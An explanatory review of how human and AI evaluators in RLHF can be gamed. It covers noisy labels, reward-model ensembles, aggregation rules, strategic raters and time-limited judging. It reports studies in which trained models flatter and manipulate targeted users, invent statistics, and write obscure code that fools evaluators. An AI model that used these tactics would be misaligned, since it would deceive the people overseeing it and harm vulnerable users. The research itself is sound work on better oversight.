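In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried a single simulated evaluator, GPT-4. It agreed with the majority of three human evaluators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%), but training on its verdicts did not produce the overoptimization that training on human judgements did. They then built thirteen simulated evaluators by giving different instructions to three OpenAI models, and reversed 25% of the verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency.

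They then tested whether the reversed verdicts or the use of thirteen evaluators caused the overoptimization. They trained reward models on comparisons with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the verdicts reversed, and used each model to pick the best of $n$ replies. Overoptimization first appeared at 25%. It did not occur with thirteen evaluators when no verdicts were reversed, but it did occur with a single GPT-4 evaluator when some were. The effect was strongest when thirteen evaluators were combined with reversed verdicts.

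Reversed verdicts can make quality fall, even though random noise in a score only slows improvement, because a reward model learns from the verdicts once and then keeps its mistakes. If the reversals happen to favour replies with exclamation marks, the reward model adds a bonus for exclamation marks every time, and the more replies it chooses from, the more reliably it finds one that gets the bonus.

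Collecting several judgements per item would reduce this kind of noise. If each judgement has an independent 25% chance of being reversed, the majority of three is reversed 15.6% of the time, and the majority of five 10.4%. Three judgements per item would bring the noise below the 17.5% at which Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimization. They did not test majority voting, and using three judgements would triple the cost of labelling the same comparisons.

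A larger pool of evaluators is no substitute for collecting several judgements per comparison. When Dubois and colleagues trained a policy on thirteen evaluators with 25% of the judgements reversed, people preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model 43% of the time, against 44% before training. A policy trained on the single consistent GPT-4 evaluator reached 50%, and one trained on real human judgements reached 55%. These results show that training on one consistent evaluator can work better than training on thirteen inconsistent ones, but they aren't evidence against variety itself, because the pool and the reversals changed together.

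The experiment also showed a preference for longer replies, which no vote would remove. People chose the longer reply 62% of the time, and the simulated evaluators did so 64% of the time. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on human judgements, the average reply had grown from 278 characters to 683. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the replies had become more accurate.

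### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also add evaluators after collecting human judgements, by training a group of reward models on those judgements and combining their scores. Such a group, called a reward-model ensemble, can correct mistakes that one model makes in learning from the judgements, but not mistakes in the judgements themselves.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, which used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Coste's team reversed 25% of the labels, because human evaluators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, and trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then used the models' combined scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies per prompt (best-of-n sampling).

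Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one model that scores an answer much too high can raise the average. More cautious rules, such as taking the lowest of the five scores, avoided this. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a small drift penalty eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

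With random labelling errors, ensembles looked close to a full solution in this experiment, at least for picking the best of $n$. The experiment did not test misconceptions shared by human evaluators, which reward models can learn and which are a harder problem.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models with further seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore did not show how differently the models would behave when optimised against.

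That disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In summarisation, replies chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. Both ensembles were the same size, so the last 2.7 points came from making the members more different.

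The gains stopped where the members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases even in the more varied ensembles:

| Training goal | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Write lists in about 50% of answers, against 8% in the human comparison data |
| Good summaries | Double their length and copy about twice as much from the source |
| Factually accurate summaries | Keep them short and leave out numbers |

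The lists were equally common, at about 8%, in the answers people preferred and those they rejected, so the human judgements gave no obvious reason to favour them. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the policy had probably moved far from the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated there in the same wrong way. The models in an ensemble tend to give different scores when replies are close in quality and resemble the training data, but they can all give similar scores to replies unlike any in that data.

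Newer studies find the same limit with language models as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined verdicts of several AI evaluators, with its true accuracy checked on grade-school maths problems. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but overoptimization set in late in training in both cases. The model had apparently found answers that fooled the evaluators in general. This is more direct evidence than Kohli's, because the model was learning from the evaluators' combined verdicts.

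Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit of a panel without training a policy on it. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem, and panels drawn from five AI judges each picked one. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it overrated its picks less. It found a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger systems. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

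Running several judges also takes more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews attempts to reduce it, for example by giving one shared model several output layers that each act as a separate scorer. These scorers may be less useful than separate judges, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that judges that shared their pretraining were less useful than those that didn't.

### More judgements per item, or more items?

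A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting several judgements of each reply and collecting one judgement each for more replies. Suppose the shop can pay for 1,000 judgements and wants to know how much the assistant's replies improve when it checks the specification sheet. The shop needs only the average quality across many replies, not the exact quality of any one.

With the earlier values, $s = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, the variance of the overall average is the variance for one reply divided by the number of replies:

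| Judgements per reply | Replies | Typical error of the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.042 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.076 |

Judging many replies once each works better than judging fewer replies several times, because each new reply brings both a new evaluator and a new situation. If a phrase in one reply misleads everybody, judging that reply again repeats the mistake, so it is better to reduce its effect by judging other replies. Real replies also differ in quality, which is another reason to judge more of them. A reward model is in a similar position to the shop, since it has to learn patterns that hold across replies. Neither approach removes an error that affects all the replies, such as a general preference for long ones.

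The balance changes when the replies themselves are expensive, as when an AI agent works for hours on a task before anyone can judge the result. If producing an item costs $c$ times as much as judging it once, the best number of judgements per item in this simple model is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-r)}{r}}$$

At $r = 0.2$, that is two judgements if an item costs the same as a judgement, and ten if it costs twenty-five times as much. A higher correlation lowers the number. With the 0.39 that Kohli found among AI judges, the second number drops from ten to about six.

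Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested how the number and quality of judgements affect reward models in more than 12,000 runs with simulated evaluators. They used between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons and error rates from 5% to 38%. More comparisons generally gave better reward models, and higher error rates gave worse ones. Each comparison had one label, so the results don't show whether a second opinion on the same item would help.

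Their analysis also suggests that choosing pairs of replies that differ more is a cheaper way to make judgements more accurate. In one worked example, evaluators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread in quality among the replies raises that to 77.8% with the same evaluators. A majority vote of three evaluators on the original pairs would reach 75% at most and cost three times as much. Comparing replies to different prompts is one way to widen the spread. In their experiments, this improved the reward models, most of all when replies to the same prompt were nearly alike.

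But easy comparisons have a drawback. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied human comparisons of summaries at Google. They assembled four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement among evaluators, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement and one drawn at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons.

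The balanced set gave the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate. The order was similar when Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a summariser and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with reference summaries. Training on the high-agreement set failed to improve two of the three overlap measures, even though its reward model had done well on the test comparisons. They suspect that high-agreement pairs teach superficial signs of quality, because one summary is so obviously better. Yet the high-agreement reward model was the best of the four at judging whether a summary matched the facts in its source. Its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings, against 0.35 for the balanced set's model.

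They did not measure reward gaming, and the random set closely resembled the balanced one, so the study provides little evidence about how hard a developer should work to balance agreement. It does bear on where a second or third judgement is worth buying. When 22 people judged one pair of summaries, they split 11 to 11, and more votes would only confirm that the summaries are about equally good.

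Gooding and Mansoor also cite figures for human evaluators. In the dataset they used, evaluators agreed 72% of the time, and taking the most common answer of three raised agreement to 77%. If each person had a 72% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the majority of three would have been right about 81% of the time. Some of the shortfall probably comes from pairs with no right answer, and some from errors the evaluators shared.

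## Who should judge, and how should disagreeing judgements be combined?

A chatbot with a thumbs-up button can have millions of evaluators, but usually only the user judges each conversation. The policy can therefore treat each evaluator differently, which it could not do if a group judged every reply.

Suppose a manipulative tactic raises the rating by 4 points with the 2% of users who fall for it and lowers it by 1 point with everyone else. If the policy used the tactic on everybody, the average change would be

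$$0.02 \times 4 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.90$$

and training would discourage it. If the policy uses the tactic only on the users who fall for it, it gains 4 points in each of those conversations and loses nothing in the others. Thousands of other users give ratings too, but they rate conversations in which the policy behaved well. Williams and colleagues saw this kind of targeting with 2% of simulated users gameable.

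The policy can gain from the tactic on average even if it can't identify for certain which users will fall for it. If a user has a chance $q$ of falling for it, the expected gain is $4q - (1-q)$, which is positive whenever $q$ is above 20%.

Now suppose the developer ignores the user's rating and has randomly chosen people judge each conversation. If they react as they would to the same tactic used on them, the expected score is −0.90, whoever the policy was talking to. Choosing judges independently of the user protects against targeting, even with only one judge. A panel of twenty gives the same expected score with less noise.

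### Judging someone else's conversation

Strangers may be harder to win over than this calculation assumes, because the policy isn't flattering them. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. A stranger reading the transcript can assess the advice without having felt understood.

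*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sampled over 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged those that might distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average where users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgements, often with signs of regret.

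This doesn't prove that users preferred the worrying replies, since they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. The classifier is also imperfect. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Still, users and an outside judge disagreed about many conversations.

The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model lacked the strong preference for these replies that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seemed to show, but training a model against it would not have removed the behaviour.

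Paying strangers to read every conversation would be expensive, so a developer might have them check a random sample and use the users' own ratings for the rest. In the example above, if strangers judge a fraction $f$ of conversations, the tactic earns an average reward of $4(1-f) - 0.9f$ with a user who falls for it. This average stays positive until strangers judge about 82% of conversations. If they judge only 10%, their verdicts have to count more than 40 times as much as a user's rating to make the average negative. The developer could instead train only on the conversations that strangers have judged, but that would throw away most of the free data that made users' ratings attractive.

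Williams and colleagues point out that outside raters do not give the same protection when they chat with the model themselves before judging its replies, as they do in some projects. The model can then pick up information about them just as it can about users. Outside raters are also no defence against a tactic that works on most people. As evidence that models learn such tactics, Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead outside raters about factual and coding questions.

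### What each kind of judge can see

The shop with the laptop could ask four kinds of evaluator, and each would miss something different.

| Evaluator | What they can see | How a policy can win them over |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own needs, and later whether the laptop suits them | Flattery, claims they can't yet check, tactics chosen for them personally |
| Paid rater | The transcript and any records the shop provides, but little of the user's situation | Length, a confident tone, mistakes that take too long to find |
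| Expert | Errors within their own field | Claims outside the field, or errors that the whole field makes |
| AI judge | Long logs and specification sheets, at low cost | Phrasing that AI models tend to overrate, and behaviour its instructions don't clearly cover |

Paid raters with the specification sheet would catch the false claim about the port, but they can't tell whether the customer would rather have a lighter machine and carry an adapter. Users know their own preferences, which is a reason to ask them what they wanted and have someone else check the facts.

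Evaluators also decide which values come first when two conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An evaluator who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that lists possible illnesses, while one who wants to reduce the user's anxiety may prefer "get some sleep". Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "discretion". In two public sets of safety judgements, they found that human evaluators had a great deal of it and often used it arbitrarily.

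The priorities of three AI models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) differed markedly from the human ones. Reward models fine-tuned on human judgements came much closer. A developer who replaces paid raters with an off-the-shelf AI judge therefore saves money but also changes the standard of judgement. All three models are old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

### When evaluators disagree without anyone being wrong

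Averaging is easiest to justify when evaluators disagree because some of them made mistakes, but they often disagree because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of replies. People disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight.

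In hand-checked samples from two datasets, people disagreed most often because they wanted different amounts of detail. This played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth, and errors in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%.

Standard reward models barely distinguish between agreement and division among evaluators. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict scores on a five-point scale from the evaluators' combined ratings. Its predicted scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when the evaluators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on those scores would receive almost as much reward for taking one side of a divided question as for giving an answer that everyone wants. AI judges similarly tend to pick a winner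 even when people are split, which penalises a model for asking what a user meant by an unclear request.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator is. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

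As a made-up example, suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point from reading about the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10. Mentioning the grant helps by 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model therefore scores it ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points, below the alternative. The score would be the same if the poorer students gained only a tenth of a point, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

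Ignoring strength of feeling can also be useful, because the 2% of users who love a manipulative reply count for only 2% of the votes, however much they love it. But pooled comparisons can't distinguish them from a small group of students who badly need a grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The developer has to learn something else about the evaluators or ask them how much they care.

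Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if evaluators compare every pair of replies equally often, a standard reward model trained on their pooled judgements ranks replies by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the alternatives. With more than two replies, the top-ranked reply may not be the one most evaluators like best. Suppose three of five evaluators like short replies best, then medium ones, then long ones, while the other two like medium best, then long, then short. Medium replies win 70% of their comparisons and short ones win 60%, so the reward model ranks medium first even though most evaluators like short best.

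| Reply | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against medium, 60% against long | 60% |
| Medium | 40% against short, 100% against long | 70% |
| Long | 40% against short, 0% against medium | 20% |

The reward model gives the medium reply the highest score, although most evaluators prefer the short one. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the medium reply last. But if the developer had left long replies out of the data, the short reply would have won, so the winner depends partly on which losing replies the developer happened to collect.

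### Mean, median or worst-off group

If evaluators give scores instead of comparisons, the developer has to choose how to combine the scores. In this made-up example, five people score four replies from 1 to 10, and the developer would want the honest reply.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with some unwelcome news | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 6.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Thrills two people | 10, 10, 6, 6, 4 | **7.2** | 6 | 4 |
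| Misleads three people | 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 5.6 | **8** | 2 |
| Vague and inoffensive | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | **5** |

None of the three rules (mean, median or minimum) selects the honest reply. Under the mean, a policy gains by delighting a few evaluators so much that their scores outweigh everyone else's mild disappointment. The median prevents this but lets the policy ignore just under half of the evaluators. Using the lowest score as the reward teaches the policy to avoid saying anything that any evaluator might dislike.

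*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the last rule to groups of people instead of individuals. It fits a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and trains the policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, with the usual drift penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The idea comes from the egalitarian principle that a society should do the best it can for its worst-off members. It would help the students who need the grant, provided the developer knows they form a group.

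Whether using the minimum rating as the reward discourages targeted manipulation depends on which group is least satisfied to begin with. When the policy manipulates only the vulnerable 2% of users, their ratings rise by 4 points and nobody else's change. If the other 98% are less satisfied, the policy gains nothing because the minimum stays the same. But people whom a chatbot can easily manipulate may be lonely or in distress, and could well give lower ratings from the start. Training would then reward only increases in those users' ratings, and manipulation would be one way to achieve them.

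Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a cautious rule that doesn't require the developer to know the groups. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply, and a wide range suggests that evaluators applied different standards. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which.

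The test prompts were jailbreaks, meaning requests worded to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of them. One version of the new model did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average predicted score, but for 13.4% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of the predicted range. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking. On harmless prompts, the new model picked the more helpful answer only slightly less often than the standard model (66.2% against 68.2%). Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores to see whether it would drift towards vague replies.

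### Evaluators who misreport

Evaluators who know how a developer combines their judgements can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the Borda example, two of the three people who like short replies could claim to prefer long replies to medium ones. The medium reply's Borda count would drop from 70% to 50%, and the short reply would win with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the developer adds up two evaluators' scores. One evaluator cares only about price information and the other only about technical detail. The first reply provides 0.5 of each, so each evaluator scores it 0.5 and the total is 1. The second reply provides 0.75 of price information and no technical detail, so its total is 0.75 and the first reply wins. But if the first evaluator pretends to dislike technical detail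 as much as she likes price information, the first reply's total drops to 0.5 and the second reply wins. The winning reply is then worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5, and nothing to the other evaluator.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single dishonest evaluator can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something none of the evaluators cares about. They also show that evaluators can manipulate the worst-off-group rule. But with $k$ evaluators, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses a classic voting result that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

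In their partial solution, the developer estimates how much weight each evaluator puts on each feature of a reply and takes the median weight for each feature. Someone who already wants more technical detail than the median evaluator can't raise the median by claiming to want a hundred times more. The method also scores each policy by a pessimistic estimate, to allow for errors in the estimated weights. In the proof, the most an evaluator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of judgements each evaluator gives.

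Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. More evaluators shrink the first term, because the median of a larger group is closer to its average. But they increase the second term unless each of them also gives more judgements. If the developer doubles the number of evaluators, each has to give four times as many judgements to keep the second term the same, or eight times as many in total. Since this is an upper limit, a real system might need fewer.

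The guarantee also requires that the policy can adjust every feature independently, which isn't always possible. For example, a reply can't become both much shorter and much more detailed. The median protects against a few liars, but not against a majority who sincerely believe that the laptop has an HDMI port. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not study how often evaluators misreport in practice. Most paid raters have little reason to misreport, but a laptop manufacturer rating the shop's assistant would have a good one.

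### Would better or more varied judges make honesty pay?

In *Appendices*, Cotra doubts both remedies when the policy is playing the training game. She expects it to respond to different evaluators by changing whom it tries to please.

Cotra first considers better-informed evaluators. A policy could answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round score the policy's honesty. A developer could repeat this at several levels, with sixth-graders judging how the policy treats third-graders, ninth-graders judging how it treats sixth-graders, and so on. The developer would hope that the policy learns to be honest with everyone, since somebody better informed always seems to be checking.

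She objects that the series has to end. A capable policy would infer that the developer can't keep finding better judges, and would behave as if the best available ones were always watching. Those judges also have blind spots. If the Catholic Church had trained an AI in the 1400s using only its most brilliant scholars, the AI would still have received more reward for agreeing with them where they were wrong.

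Even the best judges make mistakes, but the argument also requires the policy to predict roughly where those mistakes are and to gain enough reward from exploiting them. Cotra allows elsewhere in *Appendices* that honesty might be simpler for a model to learn than deception, and that this could decide the outcome if honesty earned almost as much reward. She doubts that it would, because people have large blind spots. Better-informed evaluators have smaller blind spots, so they narrow the gap in reward between deception and honesty. They can be useful without making honesty the best strategy in every case, though nobody knows how small the gap would have to be.

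Cotra then considers having people with many different backgrounds and biases judge the policy. Their errors might cancel out, leaving honesty as the only thing that pleases all of them. For instance, a developer could have a Republican judge the policy's replies to a Democrat. Cotra concedes that a policy unsure who is judging "may indeed often act less manipulatively or dishonestly". But she expects it to look for clues about its judge, to fall back on tactics such as flattery that work on almost everyone, and to do things that evaluators would discover only by investigating more carefully than they usually do.

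Whether the policy finds clues about its judge depends on how the developer assigns the judges. In the targeting experiment by Williams and colleagues, the policy got its clues from background notes describing the user, who was also its judge. If the developer draws the judge at random after the conversation ends, the conversation contains no information about that person. In the 2% example, the policy needs a 20% chance that its judge will fall for the tactic, and it could not raise that chance above 2%. Her concession is therefore stronger than it sounds when the judges are random and anonymous, and weaker when the policy is talking to its judge.

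Flattery is harder to deal with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data can favour replies that agree with the user, even when they are no more truthful. However, when people tried three AI styles and chose one for their own use, 45.4% did not choose the sycophantic one. Cotra's description of flattery as "fairly universal" therefore seems too strong, although flattery can increase reward without working on everyone. Using varied judges does not help catch actions that take a long investigation to uncover if every judge looks only briefly.

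Cotra also worries that variety could make reward gaming worse. A policy that faces many odd situations can't rely on a few simple habits, so training might reward it for working out how to get the most reward in each one. This is plausible but speculative, and she reports no experiment that tests it. Randomly chosen judges wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because a policy that can't find out who is judging has less to gain from this kind of reasoning.

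The measures Cotra thinks might help more include training evaluators to recognise manipulation and telling them to reward honest procedures instead of good results. An evaluator at the shop could check whether the assistant opened the specification sheet before it answered and whether it quoted the sheet correctly, even if she knew nothing about laptops. The customer's five-star rating wouldn't affect her verdict.

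## Does giving evaluators more time to think help?

An evaluator needs more time to check whether the shop's assistant quoted the specification sheet correctly than to give it five stars. Extra time makes gaming harder only if she can use it to find mistakes, which depends on how well hidden they are and whether she has anything to check the assistant's claims against.

Suppose an evaluator who examines a false claim for $t$ minutes catches it with probability

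$$p(t) = a\,\big(1 - e^{-t/T}\big)$$

Here $a$ is the share of false claims the evaluator could catch with unlimited time, and $T$ is the number of minutes she needs to catch about 63% of the ones she will ever catch. If the assistant gains 1 point when she misses a false claim and loses 3 points when she catches it, lying raises its score on average as long as she catches fewer than 25% of false claims.

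With the specification sheet, she might have $a = 1$ and $T = 5$ minutes. She catches 18% of false claims in one minute and 33% in two, so the second minute makes lying unprofitable. Without the sheet, $a$ might be 0.1, and lying remains profitable however long she thinks. Training can also raise $T$. If the assistant learns to bury its claims in jargon and $T$ rises to 20 minutes, the developer has to pay for nearly six minutes per reply to make lying unprofitable.

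### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people with limited time could judge a model's output before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The study covered two tasks and used a different small language model for each.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could read the passage as they did so. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether the policy's program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Wen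 and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem, of which there are 34 on average.

They trained the policy on cheaper stand-ins for these evaluators. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other to general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

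A false positive here is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates cover the same questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
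| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed, so the model had become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

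Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

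Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show how much more time or more skilled evaluators would have helped.

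The researchers did vary the reward. When they trained the policy on whether its output was actually correct, it gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the policy learned to persuade because the rewards were flawed, not because reinforcement learning always has this effect.

### A dispute about the story experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the story during training. Each was given the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. The policy was given only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut versions lacked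 the information to settle the question, so in those cases the policy could learn to defend a guess but not to work out the correct answer.

They then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the missing text to learn to answer correctly.

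However, accuracy did not fall in that last run either, even though the reward still rose. Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for all the gaming in the original setup, but their result shows that the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop accuracy from falling.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the text out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long articles either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper does not mention it and presents the training as a standard RLHF setup.

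Chandna and colleagues have cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can read the story, would produce a model as persuasive as the one tested on people. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they have not overturned the finding that people with three minutes accepted most of that model's wrong answers about the stories. They also did not retrain the policy on the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

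### Too little time, or no way to check?

An evaluator who lacks time needs a longer time limit, while one who lacks information or skill needs a document, a tool or a more expert colleague. The reward model in the story experiment lacked information. The human evaluators had the whole story, so they more likely lacked time. An average passage of roughly 3,900 words takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes they could read about a fifth of it.

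Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced the *QuALITY* dataset and compared readers with and without a time limit. They gave five people 45 seconds per question to search the passage and answer, and most of the five were wrong on half of the questions. On that harder half, the majority answer of three new readers without a time limit was right 89.1% of the time.

Part of this gap exists because Pang and colleagues kept only questions that most untimed readers considered clear and answerable. Their readers also saw no persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Even so, the comparison shows that time can matter a great deal when the answer is in the text.

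The unhurried readers did not take much longer per question than Wen's evaluators. In the main untimed task, people read a passage once and answered twenty questions about it in an estimated 50–60 minutes, or about three minutes per question. A developer can do the same by giving one evaluator many outputs about the same document, so that she needs to read it carefully only once.

A small increase in time may not improve accuracy. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot with similar questions and found almost no difference in accuracy. Even two minutes is far too short to read the passage. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, most people answered before the time ran out, so a higher limit wouldn't necessarily have made them think longer.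 People who took longer on average were also no more accurate.

When judging programs, evaluators may have lacked the right tests more than they lacked time. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a wrong program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. If the evaluator had picked four tests at random from APPS, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing them all ($0.268^4$). It would probably have passed more tests of the same simple kind too. However, this is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem. Evaluators also used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so some may have run short of time.

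Evaluators can also spend their time on the wrong features. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people assessing language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A policy can easily add all three to a wrong answer, and an evaluator who uses the extra time to look over the citations without opening them will still be fooled.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

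If careful judgements are too expensive to collect for every output, a developer could collect many quick ones and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict what people would conclude with more time to think. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, using about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

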